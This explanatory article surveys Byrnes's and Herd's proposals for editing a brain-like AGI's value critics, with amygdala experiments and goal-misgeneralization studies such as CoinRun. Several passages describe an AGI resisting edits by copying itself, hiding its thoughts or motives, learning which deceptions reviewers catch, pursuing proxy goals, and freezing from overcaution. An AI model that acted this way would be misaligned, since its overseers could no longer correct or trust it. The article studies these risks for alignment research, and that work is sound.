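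The last step relies on value spreading backwards from flourishing to the plans that promote it, and from those plans to chores such as recharging. Byrnes expects a means to end up with less value than the goal it serves. He concedes the AGI might still reflect on its life and decide it prefers one of the means. He hopes the AGI would prefer flourishing, or at least still care about it somewhat.

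Unlike a clamp, the edit would leave the critic responsive to its inputs. A plan that activated the concept strongly would score higher than one that activated it weakly, so the AGI could still compare plans. Byrnes intends the edit to happen only once, with no further rewards changing what the AGI wants. If the original rewards continued to train the critic, they could gradually undo the edit.

Byrnes thinks the AGI would not deceive itself, for example by making itself believe that hydrogen was human flourishing. It would have to plan such a change, and it would judge the plan by its existing values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon does not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide it is the moon. A commenter replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time. For instance, they value harmony and so avoid every argument, which leaves their conflicts unresolved. On this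 view, people who have mistaken an imitation for the real thing will also use the imitation to judge whether to change their minds.

The engineers would also have to make the edit after the AGI has learned the concept but before it might be able and willing to resist, perhaps by making copies of itself or hiding its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these points. He suggests widening it by keeping the AGI in a sealed environment, or by starting with passive training, in which it learns to predict data without pursuing any goals. He doesn't claim that the gap exists, but he thinks the problem may be solvable.

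Even a well-timed edit could have unwelcome results. For example, the AGI might try to stop people from enhancing themselves with technology, because the flourishing of enhanced humans would poorly match its concept of human flourishing. No human or animal has ever had motives like these, so Byrnes has no precedent to go on and assumes that other things could go wrong too. He said he had no strong reason to believe that the plan would work or that it would fail. It was the least bad plan he knew, and the one he would suggest if someone published a method for building a dangerous brain-like AGI the next day.

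### Herd's case for the plan and Byrnes's later doubts

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, was more hopeful. In a post soon afterwards, he called this plan one of the two most promising he had found. The other was for people to state goals in ordinary language for AI agents built around language models. Herd pictures the edit as a simple procedure in which engineers ask the AGI to think about human flourishing, freeze it while it does so, and strengthen the connections from the active units to the critic.

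Herd argues mainly that the plan uses the AGI's own understanding to define its goal, so nobody has to write a definition of human flourishing. The plan also acts directly on the part of the system that determines what the AGI pursues. It should need little extra design work or computing power, so developers might adopt it even if no law or agreement required it. Herd is less troubled by the timing problem than Byrnes is. He thinks engineers could pause training when the AGI understood people well but was not yet capable of escaping, because deep neural networks improve fairly predictably in training.

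He also wrote that he had found no convincing argument that the plan would fail. This is only weak evidence for the plan, because he said hardly anyone had examined it. He put the chance of catastrophe from AI at roughly 50 per cent even if the plan was as promising as he thought. He was unsure whether the AGI's new goal would last as it continued to learn and began to modify itself. Another researcher's argument had persuaded him that an AGI with a single, well-defined dominant goal would keep that goal, but the argument did not cover an AGI with several goals, or with a goal spread across many parts of a network. He worried that developers might use a promising but untested plan as an excuse to go faster.

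By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become more critical of his own plan. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of his year's work, he writes that the plan has severe problems that may or may not be solvable. His greatest concern is that it installs desires at one moment, but the AGI then keeps learning, meets new situations and extends its concepts to cases nobody considered when making the edit. He is also uneasy about giving an AGI motives so unlike those of any creature that has ever existed, and he finds the whole plan messy.

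Byrnes's alternative is to work on the rewards instead, by giving an AGI something like the innate social drives that lead some people to be kind. He thinks this has severe problems too. Those drives may produce good behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where nobody has overwhelming power, and an AGI might not meet either condition. He now sees the two plans as points on a single spectrum and dislikes all of it, but he writes that he has no better ideas.

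## What recording and stimulating the amygdala has shown

Nobody can yet read or clamp the critics of a brain-like AGI, but neuroscientists have long recorded from and stimulated the amygdala. If parts of the amygdala are critics, as Byrnes proposes, these experiments are the closest thing to a test of reading and clamping critics in a working brain.

### Cells that follow an image's value

Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, recorded 196 single neurons in the amygdalas of two monkeys. The monkeys saw abstract images, each followed after a short gap by a drink, an unpleasant puff of air in the face, or nothing. They learned to lick the spout when they expected a drink and to close their eyes when they expected the air puff. Then, without warning, the researchers swapped the outcomes of the good and bad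 images. A cell's response to an image should change after the swap if the cell tracks what the image predicts, but not if it responds only to the image's appearance.

Of the 196 cells, 100 changed. Sixty-one of these fired more when an image predicted the drink, and 39 when it predicted the air puff. In one typical cell, the image's value accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in activity during the gap, and its identity for only 8 per cent. The value signal generally appeared within about a fifth of a second of the image, well before the outcome. After a swap, the cells' activity changed, on average, within one or two trials of the change in the monkeys' behaviour. Their activity was unrelated to licking and blinking, so it was not simply driving those movements.

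More than half of the cells that fired more for good images (34 of 61) also became more active when the air puff arrived. High activity in such a cell therefore suggested something good while the monkey was waiting, but could accompany something bad when the puff arrived.

The two kinds of cell were also mixed together, with no clear clusters. An instrument that averaged their activity over the whole region could lose the difference between good and bad. This may be partly why the brain imaging mentioned earlier finds a signal for intensity.

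Recordings alone cannot show that the monkeys used these cells to decide what to do. Paton and colleagues think the close match in timing makes this likely. They expect other regions to matter too, especially the orbitofrontal cortex, which also adjusts quickly when values are swapped.

Later work has found other signals in the amygdala. *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention* reports that activity in the monkey amygdala also depends on where the animal directs its attention, both for images that predict reward and for images that predict punishment. A high reading might therefore mean only that the animal is attending to something. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* (2025) examines how amygdala neurons extract the probability and size of a reward from separate cues and then combine them.

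The code can even change within a single decision. According to *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* (2023), amygdala activity in monkeys choosing between objects first encodes the value of a particular object. It then briefly becomes a more abstract code, in which the object the monkey is looking at competes with the one it looked at last. Someone who learned to decode value from the first moments of a choice could misread the same cells a moment later. Engineers could avoid this particular problem in an AGI by training each critic on one known signal and keeping its output separate from the part that compares plans.

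### Amygdala activity as a trigger for treatment

Doctors have begun to use signals from the amygdala without knowing exactly what the signals represent. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. A closed-loop device also records brain activity and delivers the pulses only when it detects a particular pattern.

In *A pilot study of closed-loop neuromodulation for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder*, Gill, Schneiders and colleagues (2023) implanted such devices in two men whose PTSD had not responded to other treatments. Over a year, they recorded from the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Theta activity, a rhythm of about five to nine cycles a second, increased during three kinds of unpleasant experience: viewing upsetting pictures, listening to accounts of the men's own traumas, and periods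 at home when symptoms got worse. The researchers then set the devices to stimulate when low-frequency activity rose, and after a year of treatment the men's symptoms had lessened.

The researchers could use theta activity as a warning without a theory of the amygdala, because it rose in several situations, including ordinary life outside the laboratory. But the rhythm combines the activity of many neurons, so they could not tell from it whether the amygdala was predicting harm, responding to anything important or preparing a defensive reaction. This may not matter for a device that only has to detect distress, but someone who wanted to know what a patient feared would learn almost nothing from the rhythm.

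The study also had only two patients, too few to establish whether pulses triggered by the amygdala work better than pulses on a fixed schedule. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025), a review, adds that each man's treatment followed his own brain signals, so the treatments differed and are hard to compare. The review found only five studies of this kind for psychiatric disorders, with one to five participants each.

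It is also unclear what the pulses do to the signal. *Proceedings of the Third Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2016) explains that high-frequency stimulation is thought to inactivate the tissue it targets, though researchers do not fully understand how. According to the proceedings, the reason for trying this in the amygdala is that Vietnam veterans whose brain injuries had damaged the amygdala never developed post-traumatic stress disorder. If the pulses do inactivate their target, stimulation is more like reducing a critic's weight than holding its output at a chosen number.

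*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a woman whose latest episode of depression had lasted four years. Four antidepressants, electroconvulsive therapy and magnetic stimulation had not helped enough. For ten days, the researchers used ten temporary electrodes, with 160 recording points between them, to search for brain activity that went with her symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. According to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, the best signal was a fast rhythm called gamma in her amygdala. When an implanted device detected this rhythm, it sent short bursts of stimulation to a different region, the ventral striatum.

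Engineers could likewise read an AGI's norms critic and intervene elsewhere, for example by pausing the planner when the critic predicts a norm violation. This would not interfere with the critic's predictions.

The foundation calls the patient's results positive, but earlier trials give reason for caution. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes a study of 15 patients who knew they were receiving stimulation in the same general area, about half of whom responded. In a later trial of 30 patients, some received sham treatment, and there was no significant difference between the groups after 16 weeks. Another trial stopped early because stimulation seemed to work no better than a sham. One patient's improvement therefore cannot show how much the stimulation contributed, or whether timing the pulses by her amygdala activity helped.

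The woman's treatment was part of a larger trial that should help answer this. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025) describes its three stages. Doctors first use temporary electrodes to find each patient's signal and treatment site, then implant a permanent device and adjust it. In the last stage, each patient goes through three conditions in random order without knowing which is which. In one, the patient's brain signal triggers the pulses, and in another the pulses follow a fixed schedule. The trial was still under way when the article appeared.

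Researchers have also recorded from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure closely related to the amygdala. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) describes 26 patients with depression who received stimulation there and in the nucleus accumbens. Theta activity recorded shortly after surgery predicted how well they were doing 3, 6 and 12 months later, and later recordings tracked brief changes in anxiety. The main analysis of the early recordings included 17 of the 26 patients, according to *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (2025). A signal that predicts who will improve need not be a good trigger for stimulation, because a trigger has to follow changes from one moment to the next.

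### Changing the value of a memory

To edit a value, experimenters need to find the cells that represent the thing being valued. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, did this for single experiences in male mice. They used a gene that switches on in active neurons to make those neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. An antibiotic in the food blocked this process, so the researchers removed it shortly before an experience and restored it straight afterwards to label the cells that were active at the time. They could later reactivate those cells with blue light through an optical fibre.

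Some mice received electric shocks in a box, and others spent two hours with a female. The researchers labelled cells either in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that represents where an animal is, or in the basolateral amygdala. Two days later they put each mouse in a different enclosure, which it had explored before the shocks or the meeting. The light that activated the labelled cells came on only at one end. For both brain regions, mice avoided that end if their cells had been labelled during the shocks and were drawn to it if they had been labelled during the meeting.

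The researchers then reactivated the labelled cells during the opposite kind of experience. For example, a mouse with cells labelled during shocks received the light while it spent 12 minutes with two females. Afterwards, the light attracted the mouse if the labelled cells were in the dentate gyrus, but still repelled it if they were in the amygdala. The same difference between the two regions appeared when the researchers tried to turn a good memory into a bad one. Reactivating the cells without a new experience did not change how the mice responded to the light.

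The change in the dentate gyrus group also affected the natural memory. These mice froze less when they returned to the box where they had been shocked, although they had not been there in the meantime. Mice that had received light to the fear-labelled cells in the amygdala instead froze more in the box than they had during the original shocks. The researchers link this to earlier findings that reactivating such cells makes animals more prone to fear. Trying to make a memory pleasant can therefore make the fear worse if the attempt acts on the wrong cells.

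Redondo and colleagues suggest that individual cells in the basolateral amygdala are committed to either fear or reward, while cells in the dentate gyrus can connect to either kind. In support, they found that after the opposite experience, stimulating the labelled dentate gyrus cells activated fewer of the amygdala cells that had been active during the first experience. This fits the monkey recordings, where a swap changed which population of amygdala cells responded to an image. The experiment changed the connection between the dentate gyrus cells, which are like a concept in an AGI's world model, and the amygdala cells, which are like the outputs of its critics.

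This is close to the edit Herd imagines, which would strengthen the connections from a concept to the critic. But the mice learned the new value from a real reward while the light kept the memory active, whereas Byrnes and Herd would write the value in directly. The researchers could also label the right cells because they controlled when each mouse was in the box. An AGI has no comparable moment when its concept of human flourishing, and nothing else, is active.

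The division between a neutral concept and a separate value may be too simple even for mice. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) reviews evidence for this division, including recordings from another part of the hippocampus, where the activity for a particular stimulus stayed the same when researchers reversed its value. But *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reports that different hippocampal cells hold the engrams, or physical traces, of good and bad memories. If so, someone trying to edit a concept's value might find that part of the value is built into the concept.

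### Rats that pursued a painful rod

Stimulating a different part of the amygdala can make an animal pursue something that hurts it. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) reports a series of experiments on 55 rats. The researchers made neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light and put the rats in a chamber with an electrified metal rod. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated those neurons. Control rats had the same surgery and laser, but their neurons did not respond to light.

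The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a threat. The stimulated rats kept coming back, and received an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. By then they spent an average of 81 seconds per session nibbling or chewing the rod. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod.

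The rats still flinched at every shock, so the stimulation probably had not removed the pain. They also did not seem to be seeking the shock itself. They sniffed at the rod constantly and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid touching it, before getting too close. The researchers distinguish "wanting" something (being driven to pursue it) from "liking" it, and regard the experiment as strong evidence that wanting can occur without liking. The worrying result for an AGI designer is that repeated pain did not correct the attraction while the laser was on.

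The laser seems to have amplified motivations that something else had started. Rats that could choose between sugar and cocaine took whichever came with the laser 87 per cent of the time, while control rats chose about equally. But rats showed no special interest in a wooden block or a rod that gave no shock when the researchers paired either with the laser. Only 7 of 29 rats often touched a metal spout that switched the laser on, though one would expect most to have done so if the stimulation simply gave a high value to whatever the rat was doing.

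In another setting, the same stimulation increased fear. The researchers played a tone before a foot shock and activated the laser during both. In later tests, the tone made these rats freeze for longer when the laser was on. Some of them had previously been attracted to the rod. Warlow and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the reversal: the foot shock was stronger, the rats could not escape it, and it did not come from any one place, whereas they could avoid the rod by keeping away. Engineers who infer what a unit does from a single task could similarly find that driving it in a new situation has the opposite effect.

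The results also bear on the earlier clamping question of whether an artificial signal causes learning. When the researchers left the laser off, every rat that had previously been stimulated still approached the rod at least once, but after a shock they almost entirely stopped chewing it, and seven of eight touched it less than half as often as the day before. Most of the attraction therefore depended on ongoing stimulation. But some effects lasted. In a new chamber without the rod, rats worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with it. Rats that had received the laser during the foot shocks later avoided the smell of the shock chamber even with the laser off, while control rats did not.

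Warlow and colleagues had stimulated most kinds of neuron in the central amygdala at once. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the rod experiment with particular cell types. Stimulating cells that carry the D1 dopamine receptor was enough to create the attraction. These rats received about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than 2 for the controls. With the laser off, the number fell to about 2, and when the laser came back on the next day, it rose to between 11 and 12. Stimulating cells that carry the D2 dopamine receptor, or cells that release a stress-related messenger called CRF, produced no attraction. The D2 result is tentative because it comes from only four rats.

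In this study, more rats worked for the laser alone, about 60 per cent of those with stimulated D1 cells. But the rats that ignored it were almost as strongly drawn to the rod as those that worked for it. Testing whether a rat enjoys or seeks the stimulation would therefore have missed many of the rats in which it caused a dangerous attraction. Engineers checking a change to an AGI's critics would likewise have to test it around the hazards the AGI might meet, as well as in harmless surroundings.

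### Salt deprivation and a change of sign

Changes in the body can also change motivation, without laser stimulation. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran the salt experiment that Byrnes uses as an example. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, a tube released water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, all 12 rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

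The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition new to these animals. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They had always found the salt solution disgusting, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now be pleasant. They were no more interested in the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, once their salt levels were normal again, the attraction had partly reversed.

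This change of motive is faster than temporal-difference learning would allow, and it resembles reweighting. But changing the weight on a single value estimate would not be enough. If the rats had stored only a value of −5 for the lever, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 would raise the lever's contribution to −0.5, and no positive weight could raise it above zero. If a critic instead predicts five units of saltiness, the brain can give saltiness a weight of −1 in normal conditions and +1 when the body needs salt, which changes the lever's contribution from −5 to 5. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the rats must have used a memory of the taste, since their only memory of its value was bad.

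Engineers could reverse an AGI's attitude to an outcome, such as how much electricity a plan will use, only if the AGI had critics that predict that outcome.

To describe the change mathematically, Robinson and Berridge use an approach from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In simplified form, the value of a cue is

$$\tilde{V}(s) = r + \log\kappa + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the value learned from past experience and $\kappa$ represents the state of the body. In the state the animal trained in, $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learned value stands. If $r$ is −3 and the animal expects nothing afterwards, the cue becomes attractive once $\kappa$ exceeds about 20, using natural logarithms. The formula can reproduce the reversal, but it leaves open how the brain selects the right cue. If the same $\log\kappa$ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted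 nothing would have become attractive too.

The change does not affect every kind of behaviour. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action for salt often did not choose it when they first needed salt, and began to do so only after tasting salt while they needed it. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue in front of them. An AGI's habits might likewise lag behind a change of weights.

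A lack of salt also appears to change the brain's learning signals. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally lowered dopamine neuron activity in rats below its resting level. When the rats lacked salt, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The equivalent in an AGI would be to reweight the errors that train the planner.

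In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recently active neurons, but they did not record from or stimulate the amygdala. When the rats both lacked salt and saw the lever, the protein increased most in the nucleus accumbens. A hormone that signals a lack of salt acts on the central amygdala, but the experiment does not show where in the brain the change of value takes place.

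### Differences between a brain and an engineered system

Engineers would have much better access to an AGI than neuroscientists have to an animal. Paton and colleagues could sample only a tiny fraction of each monkey's amygdala, while engineers could record every unit of every critic at every moment. They would also know which signal had trained each critic, so they would not have to guess whether its output represented value, attention or a defensive reaction. They could save a copy of the system, clamp one critic, observe what changed, and repeat the test from that copy. Redondo and colleagues, by contrast, had to compare different groups of mice, and excluded 22 of 319 animals because too few of the intended cells had taken up the protein.

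Better access would not make the consequences of a change easier to recognise. A rat's attraction to a rod is visible within minutes, but a harmful motive in an AGI might affect only plans that take months, or appear only in circumstances that never arose during testing.

The animals also did not understand the experiments. A rat drawn to the rod presumably did not know that a laser was responsible, and it could not plan to damage the optical fibre or behave differently while the researchers were watching. The human patients knew they had implants, but they had agreed to the treatment and wanted it to work. An AGI might learn how its critics work from technical documents or records of its own behaviour. If it expected its engineers to change a motive it wanted to keep, it could try to prevent the change or hide the motive. No experiment on the amygdala has tested reading or stimulation in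 a subject that both understood the procedure and wanted it to fail.

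## When the concepts behind a value estimate are unknown

Engineers who build a critic know which signal trained it, but not which concepts in the AGI's world model it relies on. A norms critic might have learned to predict whether a plan will break a norm, or whether the plan resembles things people punished during training. Both versions could give the same output in familiar situations.

### Two concepts that fit the same training

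Suppose an AGI handles the post in an office, and people train its norms critic by labelling its actions. Reading a letter without the owner's permission gets −3, and reading something with permission gets 0. During training, all the forbidden letters happen to be sealed, and everything the AGI is allowed to read is open. The critic could therefore have learned to respond to missing permission or to seals.

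| Situation | Responds to missing permission | Responds to seals | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: opens a sealed letter without permission | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Training: reads a notice on the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New: copies a private letter left open on a desk | −3 | 0 | none |
| New: opens a sealed letter at its owner's request | 0 | −3 | none |

More training of the same kind would not help, because both critics already predict every label correctly. A critic could also respond partly to each concept. Let $a$ be 1 when permission is missing and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be 1 when there is a seal and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the share of the output that depends on permission:

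$$V = -3\,[\,w a + (1-w)\,b\,]$$

In training, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so $V$ is the same whatever $w$ is, and the training data do not determine $w$. It might depend on which concept was easier for the network to learn. For the open private letter, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so $V = -3w$, which could be anything from −3 to 0.

If $w$ is 0, people monitoring the critic will see a 0 for the plan to copy the letter, so the plan will look harmless. As with plan C earlier, neither a larger weight nor a veto will stop it. The engineers could find the problem by testing the critic on an open private letter, but they would first have to realise that seals might matter.

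### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of mistake on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, the video game described earlier, in which only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the tests, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

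The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Some picked up the coin on the way. The researchers calculated how often an agent would do this by accident if the coin were invisible, and the trained agents did it more often, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably, and raising that percentage improved reliability further.

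The researchers then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Someone who knew only that the critic had learned from coins would have misread a high output as a sign that the agent was about to get one.

The critic and the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, had also learned different things. The reward was for the coin, but the critic gave high values to being at the wall at the end of the level, and the policy moved right. When the researchers replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times an agent reached the wall,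 it went through and kept moving right.

CoinRun agents act without using their critic, which only helps to train the policy. In Byrnes's design, the critics evaluate each plan before the AGI acts on it, so its choices should match their evaluations more closely. The planner's habits could still differ from what the critics value, for example after a change of weights.

Maps of what the critic responds to would not necessarily have revealed the mistake. Langosco and colleagues calculated how much each part of the image affected the critic's output, and found that the wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. Hilton and colleagues' maps, discussed earlier, showed a coin raising the value estimate of another CoinRun agent. Such a map does not establish that the critic would respond the same way to a coin in an unusual place.

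An agent that misses the coin might be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal. To tell which, the researchers compare two probabilities of the path $\tau$ that the agent took. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages over agents that pursue various possible goals, and the other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies that pursue none. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$, the agent has probably learned the wrong goal. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to the goal's old position. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so engineers could not apply it directly to an AGI.

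### How much variety is enough

A little variety in training fixed the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent later found them throughout the level. An agent in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

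In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When researchers then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice was wrong, because the training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent can also come to value a means more than the goal it serves. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key let the agent open more chests. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had. A norms critic could similarly learn to value signed permission forms more than permission, and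 an AGI might then get signatures from people who did not understand what they were signing.

These are small agents in simple games, so the results do not show how often a brain-like AGI would make such mistakes. But Langosco and colleagues argue that the necessary conditions are common. The agent needs training varied enough to make it competent, and something must accompany the reward during training but not afterwards.

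### Teaching a concept by example

Byrnes suggests training critics for abstract concepts by having an AGI watch many online videos while people label them second by second. They might mark the moments that show human flourishing. He expects the resulting critic to connect most strongly to the AGI's concept of flourishing, and somewhat to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom.

If the labelled moments include people talking about human flourishing, the critic could also connect to units that represent someone talking about flourishing, in person or in a video, rather than flourishing itself. The value-editing plan described earlier has the same weakness. Byrnes would check the units by studying when they are active and what they connect to. For example, engineers could compare the units' activity when the AGI sees a contented family eating in silence and when it sees a miserable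 person reading aloud about human flourishing.

The AGI would also need to understand that the real world is real and videos are not. Otherwise, it might be just as satisfied with a film of people flourishing as with people actually flourishing. Byrnes thinks this might require training in a robot body, which could put careful developers at a disadvantage against competitors who skipped it.

### The first-person problem

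Examples on video are less useful for teaching an AGI how it should behave. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can teach it to recognise deception by other people. But the engineers want it to avoid deceiving anyone, not to dislike all deception. Byrnes would be pleased if an AGI disliked being deceptive, but if it disliked *people* being deceptive, he would want someone to shut it down before it escaped human control, presumably because it might try to stop them from deceiving.

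The "first-person problem", as Byrnes calls it, is how to turn examples of what others do into preferences about one's own conduct. It is especially hard for a concept like "I am being sincerely helpful". To find the units that represent it, engineers would have to record the AGI's activity while it was being sincerely helpful. But an AGI that was only pretending could behave identically, and the engineers would then record the activity that goes with pretending.

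The engineers could instead let the AGI act and label what it does. This is risky, because some of its actions might cause harm, and the labels would depend on what people noticed. Suppose the AGI deceives its reviewers 100 times, and they label the 90 deceptions they notice as −3 and the 10 they miss as 0. A critic that responds to all deception alike would do best on average by predicting −2.7 every time, but one that could tell which deceptions the reviewers would notice could predict every label exactly. Training the critic to predict the labels more accurately would therefore teach it which deceptions get caught.

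In CoinRun, the researchers could tell two goals apart by moving the coin, because they always knew where it was. Here, the reviewers mislabel the cases that would distinguish honesty from not getting caught. Engineers could add tests in which they secretly know the truth, but the critic might then learn to respond only to lies that engineers can check.

Byrnes has no settled solution. Engineers might find out how the AGI represents itself and use that to change what its preferences apply to. They might also learn from human social instincts, which make this kind of change all the time. For example, if all your friends start wearing green lipstick, you may want to wear it too. One commenter speculated that people's sense of a first person evolved partly to let them learn from others' experiences. Byrnes also thinks it might be enough for the AGI to want both to be honest and to avoid getting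 caught being dishonest, but he considers this approach fraught.

Byrnes wants early AGIs to regard harm they cause as much worse than harm they had nothing to do with, because he expects such systems to do nothing when in doubt. He admits that people's concern with their own part in events leads them to compete for credit and avoid blame, which might make it seem safer for an AGI to care only about results.

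### When a concept comes apart

Even if engineers find the right concept, it may not stay clear. In Byrnes's view, an AGI's concept of human flourishing would be a loose bundle of learned associations, perhaps including health, friendship, freedom and having a body. These usually occur together now, but they might not in a future where people could live as computer programs. The AGI would face this problem as soon as it considered a plan to bring about such a future.

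Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls extending a concept safely to new situations "concept extrapolation". In CoinRun there was a right answer, because the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin. Byrnes gives the example of people whose brains are partly computers. There is no comparable fact about what human flourishing would mean for them, and even their own values might not provide an answer.

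A powerful AGI that kept its old concept would look for whatever future best matched that concept. It might stop society from changing or people from enhancing themselves. Or it might decide that an endless version of the video game The Sims matched the concept better than anything it could achieve with real people. Byrnes offers these as arbitrary examples and does not claim to know what would happen.

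### Detecting doubtful cases

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect when an AGI's concepts were breaking down, even if nobody could tell what the AGI was thinking about. He lists four possible signs:

- A critic gives a wide range of possible values instead of a definite one.
- Critics that normally agree start to disagree in new ways.
- The reward-prediction error switches between positive and negative as the AGI considers different aspects of one plan.
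- The world model settles on an interpretation that it considers very unlikely.

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes distinguishes confusion from conflict. An AGI is confused if two previously reliable parts of its world model make opposite predictions. It is conflicted if it expects a plan to work but assigns very high value to some parts of the plan and very low value to others. In the trolley problem, for instance, saving several lives seems good, but doing so kills someone.

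A detector like this would not find every mistake. In the letter example, a critic that responds only to seals gives the open private letter a confident 0, with no sign of confusion or conflict to detect. Engineers could reveal the ambiguity by training several critics and encouraging them to use different concepts. If $w$ were 0.2 in one and 0.9 in another, their scores for copying the letter would be −0.6 and −2.7, and the difference would show that the training had not settled how to score it.

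In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with images from the training levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at an example of success under each function and chose the right one, and the agent then trained on it for another 100,000 steps. The researchers tested each version on 50,000 levels.

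| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of running and jumping to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two reward functions | 65.42% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

So a single answer from a person helped considerably. The researchers describe the CoinRun problem as solved, but even their best agent failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They also tested their own company's proprietary algorithm, and in only one game. The person could easily tell the two reward functions apart because each came with a picture, but Byrnes expects an AGI's thoughts to be much harder to show to people.

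### Stopping, asking and wanting to ask

The simplest response to a doubtful case is to make the AGI drop the plan. A detector could force the plan's valence to be negative, or the system could combine values using a cautious rule, such as the minimum rule discussed earlier, which takes the lowest score from several critics. Byrnes also considers applying this rule to the separate ideas that make up a thought. If a plan combines ideas worth 8, 1 and −3, its value is 8 under the maximum, 2 under the mean and −3 under the minimum. With the minimum, any idea that seems bad to the AGI can block the whole plan.

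The AGI might then do nothing. Byrnes does not mind if an early AGI sometimes freezes, as long as it isn't responsible for handling an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane. It could still do useful work, such as designing a safer successor. But if it froze all the time, its developers would keep reducing its caution until it was useful, and by then it might not be cautious enough to be safe.

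Commenters raised similar concerns. One pointed out that a bad result may always be remotely possible, so a rule against any such possibility could paralyse the system, and suggested giving losses extra weight instead. Another asked whether an AGI with no good options should gather information, talk to others and keep its options open, since doing nothing can sometimes be clearly worse. Byrnes replied that he would not yet trust an AGI to do this, though he agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy.

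The system could instead stop and ask people. Byrnes imagines engineers pausing a conflicted AGI, suppressing one side of the conflict and looking at the thought that follows. They would then rewind, suppress the other side, and strengthen whichever result they preferred. This would require much better tools for understanding an AGI's thoughts. People can explain difficult ideas to one another because they use their full intelligence, and Byrnes doubts that a simple program could do the same.

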